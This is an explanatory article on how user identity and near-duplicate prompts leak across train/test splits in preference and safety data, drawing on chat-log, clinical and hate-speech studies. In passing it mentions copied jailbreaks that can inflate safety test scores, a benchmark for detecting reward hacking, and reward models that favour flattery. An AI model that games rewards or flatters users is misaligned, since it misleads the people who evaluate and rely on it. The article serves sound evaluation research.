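In preference data, people's labels often reflect their tastes. Suppose Rosa and Tom each judge answers to their own prompts. Rosa writes formally and picks the longer answer 80 percent of the time, while Tom writes casually and picks the shorter one 80 percent of the time. If both make the same number of choices, longer answers win half the time overall, so length alone doesn't help predict which answer wins. But a reward model that learns to favor long answers to formal prompts and short answers to casual ones will correctly predict 80 percent of their new choices.

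Among other people, formal writing may be unrelated to a preference for long answers. The reward model's rule would then be right about half the time, and an assistant trained with it would give long answers to everyone who writes formally. If the evaluation data were split by prompt, the rule would look like knowledge of what makes a good answer.

The rule works because the person who wrote the prompt also judged the answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls this arrangement author-coupled labeling and suggests it may encourage flattery because people may favor answers that agree with the views in their own prompts.

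Separate labelers remove that clue, but a prolific labeler can still shape the model. Suppose Tom makes 60 percent of all judgements and still picks the shorter answer 80 percent of the time, while the other labelers don't care about length. The shorter answer then wins 68 percent of comparisons (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50). Under the scoring rule for reward models, this gives it a score about 0.75 points higher. The model does not need to recognize Tom, because his taste now affects the scores for everyone. Favoring the shorter answer would be 68 percent accurate when tested on the same labelers' choices, but only 50 percent accurate on the choices of new labelers who don't care about length.

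Real labelers differ in this way. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed ratings by 1,396 people in PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations. Longer answers to the same prompt generally got higher ratings, and answers with refusals or disclaimers got lower ones. The average standardized weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. Someone one standard deviation below the average therefore barely rewards length (0.06), while someone one above rewards it strongly (0.40). People also differed consistently in how much they penalized refusals.

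Groups of contributors also differ. Movva et al., in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that visitors to LMArena, a website for comparing models, tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. Reddit users preferred jokes and informality, which labelers in PRISM and another preference dataset disliked. In a dataset with many judgements per labeler, Movva et al. predicted choices better by learning separate weights for each person.

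Labelers can also disagree about how to refuse, as well as how often. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined comparisons on which labelers had disagreed and found that some disputes were over which of two refusals was better and others were over how to organize an answer. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* introduces models that learn each labeler's safety rules from that person's labels alone. If models built for this purpose can learn those rules, a reward model may learn some of them by accident.

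Reward models can also exaggerate the habits in their data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how strongly certain surface features of an answer correlate with preference for it. The average correlation was +0.36 for trained reward models and −0.12 for people, so the models tended to reward features that people slightly disliked. The paper traces this to patterns in widely used training data but does not sort that data by labeler, so the patterns could come from a few prolific people or from habits that most labelers share.

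### Shuffling labels between users

Chaibub Neto and colleagues devised a way to check for identity confounding in a model with a prompt-level split. It works when each person has a single label. Suppose a company trains a classifier to tell from one prompt whether the author's account belongs to a group that it has banned for misuse. The test has four steps:

1. Train and test the classifier on a prompt-level split and record its score.
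2. Shuffle the labels between users, so that each user gets someone's label at random and all of that user's prompts carry it, in both training and test.
3. Train and test again on the same split.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times. Chaibub Neto and colleagues did so 1,000 times.

After the shuffle, the labels are unrelated to misuse. But Ana's test prompts still have the same label as her training prompts, so a classifier that recognizes Ana can get them right. If the shuffled scores center on an AUC of 0.5, the classifier gains nothing from recognizing people. If they center on 0.85, it can do well without learning anything about misuse.

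The real score adds more information. If P is the number of shuffles, m₀ the real score and mᵢ the score after shuffle i, then

p = (number of shuffles with mᵢ ≥ m₀) / P.

A small p-value means the classifier has learned something about misuse beyond who the users are. In voice recordings from 22 people, the AUCs with shuffled labels centered on 0.95 and the AUC with the real labels was no better, so the program had learned little or nothing about the disease.

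With a user-level holdout, shuffled scores always center on chance, because the classifier has no earlier prompts from the test users. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017), an earlier and more technical paper, explains why the shuffling test is better than just comparing scores from the two kinds of split. A model may do badly on new people because its training data was too narrow, even if it never learned to recognize anyone. The shuffling test uses only one split, so narrow training data can't produce a result that looks like recognition. Its main drawback is that the model must be retrained after every shuffle, which would take a great deal of compute for a large language model.

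Preference data needs a different version of the method, since one labeler makes many different choices. Chaibub Neto and colleagues say that their method does not directly apply to such cases and suggest restricted shuffling. In *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, for example, researchers working with brain scans shuffled the values they wanted to predict only among people scanned at the same site. This kept any differences between sites but broke the link between each scan and its value.

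A tester could shuffle each labeler's safety labels among the items that person judged. A strict labeler would still have many "unsafe" labels, but on random items, so a model could predict them only by recognizing the labeler. This version would miss Rosa's taste for long answers, though, because shuffling her choices also breaks their link with length. A developer needs to test on new labelers to detect a taste like that.

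### When the effect should be small

Identity confounding should be weak when many people contribute a few items each. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found that the shuffled scores moved toward chance as they added people and used fewer recordings from each. Kandpal and colleagues found the same with five documents per user. In PRISM, where people had a median of six conversations, Chen and colleagues tried to predict which answers a person would rate higher. A model that treated everyone alike ordered 65.8 percent of pairs correctly. Adding weights learned from the same person's other conversations lowered this by 0.02 points, so even perfect recognition of the user would have gained that model almost nothing. A better model without personal information added 1.11 points.

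A model needs little data to recognize a user. With only five prompts per user to learn from, Patel and colleagues used word counts to identify the right author from 1,034 candidates 39 percent of the time. Six conversations are probably enough to identify many people but not to learn their tastes. The risk should also be low when labels don't depend on the person, as with a sum that has one right answer.

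Even when the average number of prompts per user is low, a few prolific users can dominate the data. If 9,990 users write 3 prompts each and another 10 write 3,000 each, the average is only about 6, but a prompt-level split would draw about half of both the training and test sets from those 10 users.

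## How do near-duplicate prompts slip across a split?

Near-duplicate prompts differ only in small edits, filled-in fields or paraphrase. A model may get a test prompt right because it trained on a near-duplicate, whoever wrote it. Splitting by user keeps each person's near-duplicates on one side, but two people who send the same text can still land on opposite sides.

### Where near-duplicates come from

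The table lists the main sources of near-duplicates, with examples from the two invented companies where they fit. "Grouping by text" means keeping similar prompts on the same side of the split, no matter who wrote them.

| Source | Example | What keeps the copies together |
|---|---|---|
| Retries | Ben dislikes an answer and sends the same prompt again | User-level holdout |
| Edits | Ben adds "in a warmer tone" and resends | User-level holdout |
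| Personal templates | Ana changes Lisbon to Oslo in her message about late flights | User-level holdout |
| Conversation history | The third and fourth turns of one chat, each stored with everything before it | User-level holdout |
| Workplace templates and system prompts | Carla and Dan both ask for explanations "to a patient in plain words" | Organization-level holdout |
| Popular public templates | Strangers copy the same prompt from a website | Grouping by text |
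| Copied jailbreaks | Strangers paste the same prompt for getting around a model's safety rules | Grouping by text |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before every user's message. If a software company gives all its customers the same system prompt, even holding out whole organizations leaves copies of it in the training data.

Chat software usually resends the whole conversation with each new message, which creates a lot of repetition. Schelpe (2026), in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured this on 5,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT logs, and found that 80.34 percent of the bytes were repeats. In a conversation of n equally long turns, the repeated share is 1 − 2/(n + 1), which reaches 80 percent at nine turns. A dataset that stores each turn as a separate item has the same overlap, and a prompt-level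 split would put overlapping items in both training and test.

A user-level holdout prevents this only if the IDs identify users correctly. The larger version of WildChat uses scrambled IP addresses as IDs, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes late in the data in both daily conversations and distinct addresses. If one program sent the same template from many addresses, a holdout by address would treat it as many users and could put copies on both sides of the split.

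Templates that several people share cross the split even when the IDs are perfect. Suppose k users send the same template and each user has a 20 percent chance of going to the test set. The chance that the template appears on both sides is

1 − 0.2^k − 0.8^k.

This is 32 percent for two users, 89 percent for ten, and 99 percent for 20. Popular templates can have far more users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which trained models to imitate chat users, found one WildChat template in as many as 81,196 conversations.

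Copied jailbreaks matter most for a safety test. If a model learns from its training data to refuse a well-known jailbreak, and a held-out user pasted the same text, the model can pass by recognizing it. The result would be weak evidence of how the model handles a jailbreak that nobody has posted yet.

### How to find them

The simplest way to find duplicates is to compare exact hashes. A hash function turns each text into a short code, and identical texts always get the same code. Comparing codes catches exact retries and pasted prompts, but it misses prompts that differ by even one letter, because their codes are different.

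Containment checks whether one text appears inside another. It catches conversation histories and prompts pasted into longer messages. A strict version misses a match if someone edits a word in the middle, and very short prompts cause false alarms because a word like "thanks" appears in thousands of messages. Ouyang and colleagues used a related check for long shared openings. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) introduced a version for large training sets that finds any long string repeated word for word, even when the surrounding text differs.

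An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and an n-gram overlap check finds runs that two prompts share. A 7-gram check would match Ana's requests about Lisbon and Oslo, which share their first ten words. It would miss Carla's and Dan's requests, because the phrase they share, "to a patient in plain words", is only six words long. Checking for shorter runs would catch that phrase, but also many that unrelated people use.

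A program can measure the total overlap between two prompts instead of looking for one long run. Jaccard similarity divides the number of n-grams that appear in both prompts by the number that appear in either, so it runs from 0 to 1. But a million prompts make about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare one by one.

MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of those comparisons. It works in three steps:

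1. Apply a hash function to every n-gram in a prompt and keep only the smallest result. Repeat with other hash functions until each prompt has a list of, say, 100 numbers. At any position in the list, two prompts have the same number with a probability equal to their Jaccard similarity.
2. Cut each list into b bands of r numbers.
3. Flag two prompts as possible duplicates if all the numbers match in at least one band.

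If the similarity is s, a given band matches with probability s^r. The chance that at least one of the b bands matches is therefore

1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

*MFAQ* (2021), a collection of question-and-answer pages from the web, had near-duplicates such as hotel pages with the same question about airport shuttles and only the hotel's name changed. It used 20 bands of five numbers to flag such pairs. At a similarity of 0.8, each band matches with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and the chance of flagging the pair is 99.96 percent. At 0.4, each band matches with probability of about 0.01, and the chance falls to 19 percent.

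These settings suit long pages better than short prompts. The next table applies them to three pairs from the invented data and one paraphrase, using three-word n-grams.

| Pair | Longest shared run | Jaccard similarity | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's Lisbon flight and Ana's Oslo flight | 10 words | 0.57 | 72% |
| Ana's Lisbon flight and Ben's Rome train | 8 words | 0.38 | 14% |
| Carla's blood test and Dan's heart scan | 6 words | 0.33 | 8% |
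| Ana's Lisbon flight and "Politely tell a traveler that the Lisbon flight is delayed" | 1 word | 0 | 0% |

Changing one word alters three of the 11 three-word runs in Ana's prompt, so two prompts that look almost identical have a similarity of only 0.57. Comparing single words instead would raise the similarity to 0.83, but would also match prompts that merely use the same vocabulary.

MinHash can also flag pairs that are not really similar, so *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the training of an open language model, computes the true Jaccard similarity within each flagged cluster before deleting anything. It also splits its 12.7 billion documents into 32 parts and searches each part separately, which misses pairs that fall in different parts. That may be acceptable for thinning out training data, but to check a split, a developer has to compare every test prompt with the whole training set.

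Embedding similarity can catch paraphrases. A model converts each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program flags pairs whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. The results depend on the similarity cutoff. The program may flag "write a friendly reply" and "write an unfriendly reply" as near-duplicates, although they need opposite answers. It may also miss two uses of the same translation template because the pasted passages are about different things.

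### How much repetition chat logs contain

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) cleaned two releases of WildChat for training simulated users. They removed identical conversations, kept only English ones, and then dropped every conversation whose opening prompt contained a 7-gram that appeared more than 100 times. In *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights*, Zhang, Kim and Deng (2025) cleaned WildChat using MinHash on 4-grams to prepare a set of questions about trends in the logs.

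| Data | Method | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M | Exact hash | 837,989 | 826,319 | 1% |
| WildChat-4.8M | Exact hash | 3,199,860 | 2,869,082 | 10% |
| WildChat-1M, English | Frequent 7-grams | 474,405 | 301,396 | 36% |
| WildChat-4.8M, English | Frequent 7-grams | 1,016,665 | 247,830 | 76% |
| WildChat, full version | MinHash | about 990,000 | about 520,000 | about 47% |

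These percentages measure different things. The exact hash covers whole conversations, so the same prompt with two different answers counts as two items. This is probably one reason the first two figures are so low.

The 7-gram filter removes every copy of a frequent template, and it can also remove prompts that are not duplicates. If more than 100 people open with "can you help me write a letter", the filter removes all their conversations, even if the letters are unrelated. A template that appears 100 times or fewer can stay. Suh and colleagues attribute the 76 percent to the many repeated queries in the larger release, which fits the spikes in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*. However, they used the same cutoff of 100 for both releases, and ordinary phrases exceed it more easily in a collection twice the size.

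Zhang and colleagues' cutoff is unclear because their settings are inconsistent. They list seven bands of three numbers per conversation, which would require 21 hash functions, but they list only nine. A pair of conversations with a similarity of 0.4 would have a 37 percent chance of being flagged with 21 hash functions, but an 18 percent chance with nine, which fill only three bands.

The WildChat releases that Suh and colleagues used also leave out conversations that an automatic filter marked as toxic. The larger release leaves out 1.54 million of them. Copied jailbreaks are therefore probably more common in the original traffic than in these counts.

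Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) has less repetition by the available measures. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) analyzed 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20.14 percent on average and by 26.5 percent in the month with the most duplicates. In January, 7.3 percent of the December prompts appeared again word for word. Also counting prompts with an embedding similarity above 0.95 raised this to only 9 percent, but such a high cutoff would miss many paraphrases.

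Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 comparisons from an earlier period, May to December 2024. It found that about 75 percent of each day's prompts differed significantly from every prompt on any previous day. The duplicates were largely greetings. A greeting that appears in both training and test inflates a score less than a copied math problem would, since most models can already answer "hello".

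*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a collection of a million conversations from the same group's website, warns of a "significant amount" of duplicate and low-quality data. The site did not register users, so a developer splitting the collection has little but the text to group by. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) removed prompts with matching 10-grams from about 500,000 of its English opening prompts to prevent contamination.

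A user-level split can be combined with a filter for repeated templates. *Flipping the Dialogue* removed the frequent WildChat templates found by hand, then split the rest by user. The opening prompts in training and test still had a 7-gram overlap of 4.19 percent, some of which must be ordinary phrasing. This overlap was measured after both steps, so it does not show how much the user-level split alone would have left.

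### What removing them does to scores

Preference data can overlap with the benchmarks used to test reward models. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared several preference datasets with RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. They counted prompts that shared runs of 7 to 13 words (n-grams).

| Preference dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Matching prompts in the dataset |
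|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, cleaned version | 460 | 445 |

Most of the matches in the first Skywork version came from prompts generated by the language model Llama 3.1 405B. RewardBench's maintainers suspect that the model had trained on the benchmark's prompts and reproduced them. Splitting by user could not separate such copies, because no user wrote them. Cleaning removed 92 percent of the matching training prompts, yet two thirds of the affected benchmark prompts still had a match. Developers should therefore count the test prompts that still have a match as well as the copies removed.

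After retraining on the cleaned data, the smaller reward model's average rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger one's from 93.8 to 94.3. The averages should have fallen if the overlap had inflated them. Removing every remaining match gave almost the same results. Liu and colleagues suggest that the deleted pairs may have reflected preferences that differed from the benchmark's. A repeated prompt helps a reward model only if the answer preferred in the training data is also the kind labeled better in the test.

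The deleted pairs may also have been bad training data. *RM-R1* (2025) found that in the part of the dataset they came from, every rejected answer contained a marker for the start of a chat message, and no preferred answer did. A reward model could learn to look for the marker instead of judging the answer. Deleting some of these pairs could have improved the model enough to hide a loss from the missing overlap. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* points to a similar difficulty, since removing duplicates sometimes reduced its models' error in predicting text by up to 10 percent on a standard measure.

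An experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* added familiar data instead of removing it. It trained three copies of a model with 0, 30 or 70 percent of their training data from Chatbot Arena, then tested them on 500 hard prompts from the same site. GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose their answers over those of Llama 3.1 8B 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of the time. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the three copies scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent, so the added data did not make the model better at everything. But the gain on the Arena prompts could come from near-duplicates, from familiar topics or from learning the style of answer that GPT-4o tends to choose.

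Neither experiment isolates the effect of near-duplicates. To do that, a developer could train one model without the near-duplicates of the test prompts and another without an equal number of random prompts, then give both the same test. Until someone does this with a user-level holdout, it is hard to say how many points near-duplicates add to a typical alignment score.

### Choosing what to group by

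Splitting by text requires a grouping key, the feature that decides which items must stay together. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) groups items by exact prompt. The benchmark tests whether a model can spot reward hacking, exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. It combines 92,761 rows from 11 public datasets, several of which pair the same prompt with a hacking answer and an honest one.

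When a prompt appears with both a hacking answer and an honest answer, a random split could put the hacking answer in training and the honest one in test. A detector that had memorized the prompt's training label would get the test item wrong, while one that had learned what the task required might classify it more easily, so the leak could raise or lower the score. Quan and colleagues hash each prompt and keep all rows with the same hash on one side of the split.

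This key keeps identical prompts together, but two versions of a coding task that differ by one word get different hashes and may end up on opposite sides of the split. *RH-Detect* also holds out each of six source datasets in turn, which keeps variants within a dataset together. On this stricter test, training still improved detection on five of the six datasets.

A key that looks sensible can fail completely. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build a classifier that rates the urgency of patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. A program generated the first dataset, a million rows in four languages, by combining 184 symptom phrases with different openings, times and closing lines. The symptom phrase determined each row's label.

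One of the test sets held out whole "families" of rows, but the same phrase could occur in more than one family, and all 114,321 test rows contained a phrase that also appeared in training. The project's automatic checks for identical texts and shared families both correctly reported zero. Nobody read a third field in the same file, which recorded that 100 percent of the test rows had leaked.

For the second dataset, 330,000 rows built from 165 phrases, Bayizere grouped by phrase and added a containment rule. If one phrase contains another, or contains its words in the same order, both go on the same side of the split. This still missed pairs that describe one condition from two points of view. A patient might write "I have a fever and a rash all over my body", while a relative writes the same about a child. In Kinyarwanda, the verb changes as well as the subject. The two phrasings have a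 word-level Jaccard similarity of 0.40, far below the project's near-duplicate cutoff of 0.85.

Bayizere counted 61 conditions with both phrasings. In 60 of them, the two phrasings were in separate groups because comparing the texts had not linked them. The project's published code cannot reproduce this count. The solution was to use the authors' own records of the phrases written for each condition. Developers of alignment tests could do the same by recording which template, scenario or earlier prompt each new prompt came from. Someone who later receives only the finished prompts may be unable to work out where they came from.

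### When repeated prompts are real traffic

Removing near-duplicates can make a test less realistic, because people send the same greetings and popular templates. A new user who pastes one of these templates benefits if the model has seen it before. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* kept its duplicates "to reflect the real-world distribution."

But the number of copies of a prompt in a log may not show how many people want something. One program could account for thousands of conversations, and a template popular this month may disappear by the next. A score on the raw log also combines the model's ability to handle requests it has seen before with its ability to handle new ones.

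A developer can keep the repeated prompts and report them separately. To do this, the developer labels each test prompt by whether the training data contains a near-duplicate, then reports each group's error rate and share of the traffic. *LLM360 K2* (2025) similarly recommends keeping information about duplicates in web text so that others can rebuild the natural mix or choose different weights.

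As with known and new users, a developer can then weight the two error rates by whatever mix of traffic they expect. Safety tests should give new prompts more weight than their share of traffic, because an attacker whose copied jailbreak fails can write another.

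## What did other fields learn from splitting by person or site?

Medical studies often record each patient many times. Researchers can assign individual recordings to training or test at random (splitting by record), like a prompt-level split, or keep all of a patient's recordings on one side (splitting by person), like a user-level holdout. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) compared the two in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* and found that nearly half of the studies they reviewed had split by record, even though the programs were meant for new patients.

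### Recognizing people by how they move

Saeb and colleagues use four imaginary people, each walking at a constant speed, to explain the problem. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 meters per second. The other two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2 meters per second. A program that treats slow walking as a sign of the disease gets the fastest and slowest walkers right and the middle two wrong, so it would be right about half the time on new people.

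Now suppose each person supplies ten recordings and the researchers split by record. When the program judges one recording of the slower healthy person, it can use that person's other nine, all at exactly 0.4 meters per second and all labeled healthy. Nobody else walks at that speed, so the program labels the recording correctly. It scores 100 percent by using speed to recognize people.

The researchers then ran a test on real data from 30 people who carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, walking, lying down and going up or down stairs. A program had to name the activity from a 2.56-second record of motion. The dataset has 10,299 such records, about 343 per person. The researchers used cross-validation, which means dividing the data into parts called folds, training on all but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating until every fold has been the test set.

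| People | Folds | Error when split by person | Error when split by record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 27% | about 2% |
| 30 | 2 | 9% | about 2% |
| 30 | 30 | about 7% | about 2% |

Everyone in this dataset did all six activities, so recognizing a person would not reveal the answer. The program must have benefited from data on how that person sits or climbs stairs, and perhaps from near-duplicates, since two records can come from the same stretch of walking. The experiment resembles chat data more closely than the walking-speed example does, because one user's prompts also call for many different answers.

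A simulation let Saeb and colleagues control how much people differed. They generated each measurement with the formula

y = aβ + bu + cv + dε.

Here β is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, u is a fixed trait of the person, v changes from one recording to the next, and ε is a small effect that everyone shares. Raising b makes people easier to tell apart. The researchers simulated between 4 and 32 people with 100 recordings each, then compared the error measured under each kind of split with the program's error on ten more simulated people.

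With few people and strong quirks, the error stayed low under a split by record but rose steeply under a split by person. The error on the ten new people was close to the error from the split by person. The gap between the two splits narrowed as the number of people grew, because one person is harder to pick out among 32 than among 4, but splitting by record still underestimated the error with 32 people.

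### A review of 62 studies

To see how often this happened, Saeb and colleagues searched for studies published after 2010 that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes. They screened the first 200 of 369 results and kept 62. They counted a study as split by record if it described a random split of the whole dataset, used more folds than it had people, or put the same people in both the training and test sets. They excluded studies whose method they could not determine.

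Of the 62 studies, 28 had split by record and 34 by person. Among the 47 with usable accuracy figures, the median error was 5.6 percent for studies split by record and 13 percent for those split by person. These studies covered different conditions and sensors, so the review can't show that the choice of split caused the whole difference. The direction of the difference is the same as in the experiments.

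Other researchers cited studies that split by record about as often as the rest (a median of 9 citations versus 10.5), so a misleading test apparently did little to reduce a study's influence.

### The dispute over splitting by person

Two reviewers of the paper, Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, published their views together with a reply from its authors in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017).

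Little objected that splitting by person can break cross-validation's basic assumption that training and test data follow the same distribution. If each person has their own typical range of values, a random split puts the same mix of people in both sets, but holding out one person creates a test set that may not resemble anyone in the training set. In speech data from people with Parkinson's disease, Little found a detectable mismatch like this for every person on the feature examined.

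This mismatch could also cause underfitting, where the program fails to learn a pattern it needs. If only one person's recordings show the pattern, holding out that person removes it from training. Little argued that underfitting could explain the higher errors in the smartphone experiment, even if the program never learned to recognize people.

Little also warned that other misleading patterns survive a split by person. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a program can learn to detect age instead of disease. It will do well on held-out people too, because their ages follow the same pattern. Readers may then trust the result because the study used the recommended split. Little suggested trying both splits and, if the results differ unexpectedly, finding and fixing the cause.

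Varoquaux argued that the intended use should determine the split. A program that diagnoses new patients needs to be tested on new patients, while one that predicts how a known patient will fare needs to be tested on that patient's later measurements. In a study of brain scans from several sites, Varoquaux and coworkers held out whole sites to test whether their diagnostic markers would work elsewhere.

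Researchers can also choose test data to rule out a particular shortcut. Older people tend to move more in a brain scanner, which changes the images, so a program that estimates age from them might be detecting movement instead. Varoquaux describes a study that checked for this by testing on a subset of people in which age and movement were unrelated. The same approach would work for Little's example if researchers could find enough older healthy people and younger patients.

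Varoquaux also advised against leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on one item at a time, because such small test sets measure error poorly. The usual recommendation is to hold out 10 to 20 percent of the data and repeat the split many times. Little had a similar concern about leaving out one person at a time, since results can vary widely when a study has few people and they differ a lot.

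In their reply, Saeb's team agreed that some programs should train on a patient's earlier data. But they pointed out that a random split is still wrong for those programs, because it also trains them on data recorded after the test data. For programs meant for new patients, they argued that a held-out person is as good a test as any other stranger, provided the study recruited people at random from the population the program will serve. They added that splitting a small study by record could let researchers "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from nose length.

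They were more worried about developers who keep adjusting a program after seeing its test results. Splitting by person does not prevent this, so they recommended large datasets with a test set set aside from the start, or a new study planned in advance.

The argument about distributions depends on who will use the program. Little is right that a random split matches future recordings if they come from the same people. But new people will each bring an unfamiliar range of values, so the mismatch that Little found is part of what the test should measure. Yuan and colleagues' two-step model, which selects a person and then that person's items, describes the case with new people.

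The point about underfitting is stronger, and the smartphone results support it. The error fell from 27 percent with one person in training to 9 percent with 15 and about 7 percent with 29, so having too few people caused much of the initial error. The 27 percent was still a fair estimate for a program trained on one person, but it would be too pessimistic for a final version trained on all 30. A gap between the two splits also can't prove that a program recognizes people, which is why Chaibub Neto and colleagues developed their shuffling test.

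Later researchers have cited underfitting as a reason to discount lower scores. In *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, Chopra, Moroni and colleagues (2021) used three blood samples from each of 24 minipigs to predict which would survive radiation. Splitting by record gave equal or higher accuracy, and they called the estimate from splitting by animal "downwardly biased". But each test held out only 6 of the 72 samples, so training lost little data. With nine genes, their best model scored about 95 percent even when they split by animal. However, only seven animals died, so leaving one or two of them out of training could have mattered.

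### Brain scans and heart recordings

Two later studies found large gaps with other kinds of data. Rumala (2023), in *How You Split Matters*, trained neural networks to sort brain scans from repeated visits by 111 people into healthy, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease. Mousavi, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, used 124,427 home heart recordings from 7,412 people. They measured the correlation between estimated and actual blood pressure, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

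| Task | Split by person | Split by record |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, T1 type, accuracy | 67.1% | 97.3% |
| Brain scans, T2 type, accuracy | 61.6% | 93.3% |
| Systolic blood pressure, correlation | 0.29 to 0.35 | 0.56 to 0.61 |
| Diastolic blood pressure, correlation | 0.37 to 0.38 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

Rumala then tested the T1 networks on 26 more people. Accuracy was 42.2 percent for networks from the split by person and 38.7 percent for those from the split by record, while guessing would give about 33 percent. The difference between the two splits was not statistically significant. The split by record had therefore overestimated accuracy by almost 59 percentage points, and the split by person by 25.

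Rumala suggests that the networks were trained on too few people. That could explain low accuracy in general but not the drop from 67 to 42 percent, because the same networks produced both scores. The new people may have been harder to classify, or the developer may have chosen settings that suited the original data, a risk Saeb's team had warned about.

The blood pressure study, which used a much larger dataset, shows that higher scores can hide how little a model's inputs help. When Mousavi and colleagues split by person, the average error for men's systolic pressure was 11.8 millimeters of mercury. Always guessing the training average would have given an error of 12.3, so the heart recordings added very little. The researchers conclude that this method can't reliably estimate blood pressure, and that many earlier studies reported better results because they had few people, too few features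 or the same people in training and test.

However, their comparison changed the number of recordings per person as well as the method of splitting. They used at most six recordings from each person when splitting by person, but every recording when splitting by record, including 3,689 from one person. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from giving more weight to people with many recordings, whom the model had the best chance to learn about.

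### Hateful posts from a few authors

Research on detecting abusive language offers a closer parallel to a safety filter trained on users' prompts. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) examined a popular dataset of about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. The researchers could recover 14,949 of the tweets, by 1,590 users, and just two of those users had written 65 percent of the hateful ones. By their calculation, a program that labeled those two users' tweets hateful and everyone else's harmless would have an F1 score of 87 percent.

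Arango and colleagues retested two systems that had reported F1 scores of 93 and 94 percent on this dataset. They first fixed other leaks in both systems. One system had learned its numerical representation of words from the test tweets as well as the training tweets. The other made three copies of every hateful tweet before a random split. With 15 percent of the data in the test set, each hateful tweet had a 38 percent chance (1 − 0.15³ − 0.85³) of having copies in both the training and test sets.

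The table gives the average F1 score across classes, in percent.

| Test | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, with leaks | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Leaks fixed, same users in training and test | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| Different users in training and test | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Different users, more varied data | 78.4 | 75.8 |

The first two rows use three classes (racist, sexist and neither) and the last two use only two (hateful and harmless), so the drop from the second row to the third does not exactly measure the effect of new users. But the systems clearly failed on new users, detecting only 15.4 and 3.5 percent of their hateful tweets.

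For the last row, Arango and colleagues limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from another dataset. This left 7,006 tweets, about half as many as before. They also trained both systems separately on the original and new data, then tested them on a third collection. With the new training data, the F1 score for hateful tweets rose from about 21 percent to 53 percent for one system and 62 percent for the other. The greater variety of authors probably helped, but the added tweets also brought new topics and came from a different labeling project.

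Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found the same imbalance, with one author responsible for 99 percent of the racist tweets in their copy of Waseem and Hovy's dataset. They also found a problem that a split by author would miss. Waseem and Hovy had collected many tweets about women as football commentators, so words like "football" and "sport" appeared almost only in abusive tweets. A classifier trained on the dataset labeled 70 percent of 500 other tweets containing "football" or "sport" as abusive, although at most about 5 percent were.

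Held-out authors from the original collection would have used those words the same way, just as held-out patients would repeat the age pattern in Little's example. Wiegand and colleagues therefore recommend testing on a separately collected dataset. Their classifier's F1 score fell from 80.5 percent within the original dataset to between 53 and 62 percent on five others.

In some hate-speech data, a few authors still account for most of the posts. *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off* (2026) recovered 9,523 tweets from a set of about 16,000, and three authors had written 69 percent of the recovered tweets. Its other source, about 22,000 Reddit comments, is much more even, with at most 100 comments from any user. Creators of hate-speech datasets can therefore keep a few people from dominating the data by collecting posts from enough users.

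### Product reviews and the worst-served users

Researchers have also built public tests that separate users from the start. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for models in unfamiliar conditions, includes one in which a model reads an Amazon review and predicts its rating from one to five stars. The main test set uses different reviewers from the training set. In the version that later studies use, the training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the main test set has 75 reviews from each of 1,334 others. Another test set has further reviews by people from the training data, so researchers can also measure a participation gap.

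*WILDS* scores models by their 10th-percentile user accuracy. A tester calculates the model's accuracy for each new reviewer, sorts the reviewers from worst to best and takes the accuracy one tenth of the way up. About 133 of the 1,334 reviewers get worse results than this. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) explains that the goal is a model that works well for a wide range of reviewers, and a good average can hide poor results for many of them.

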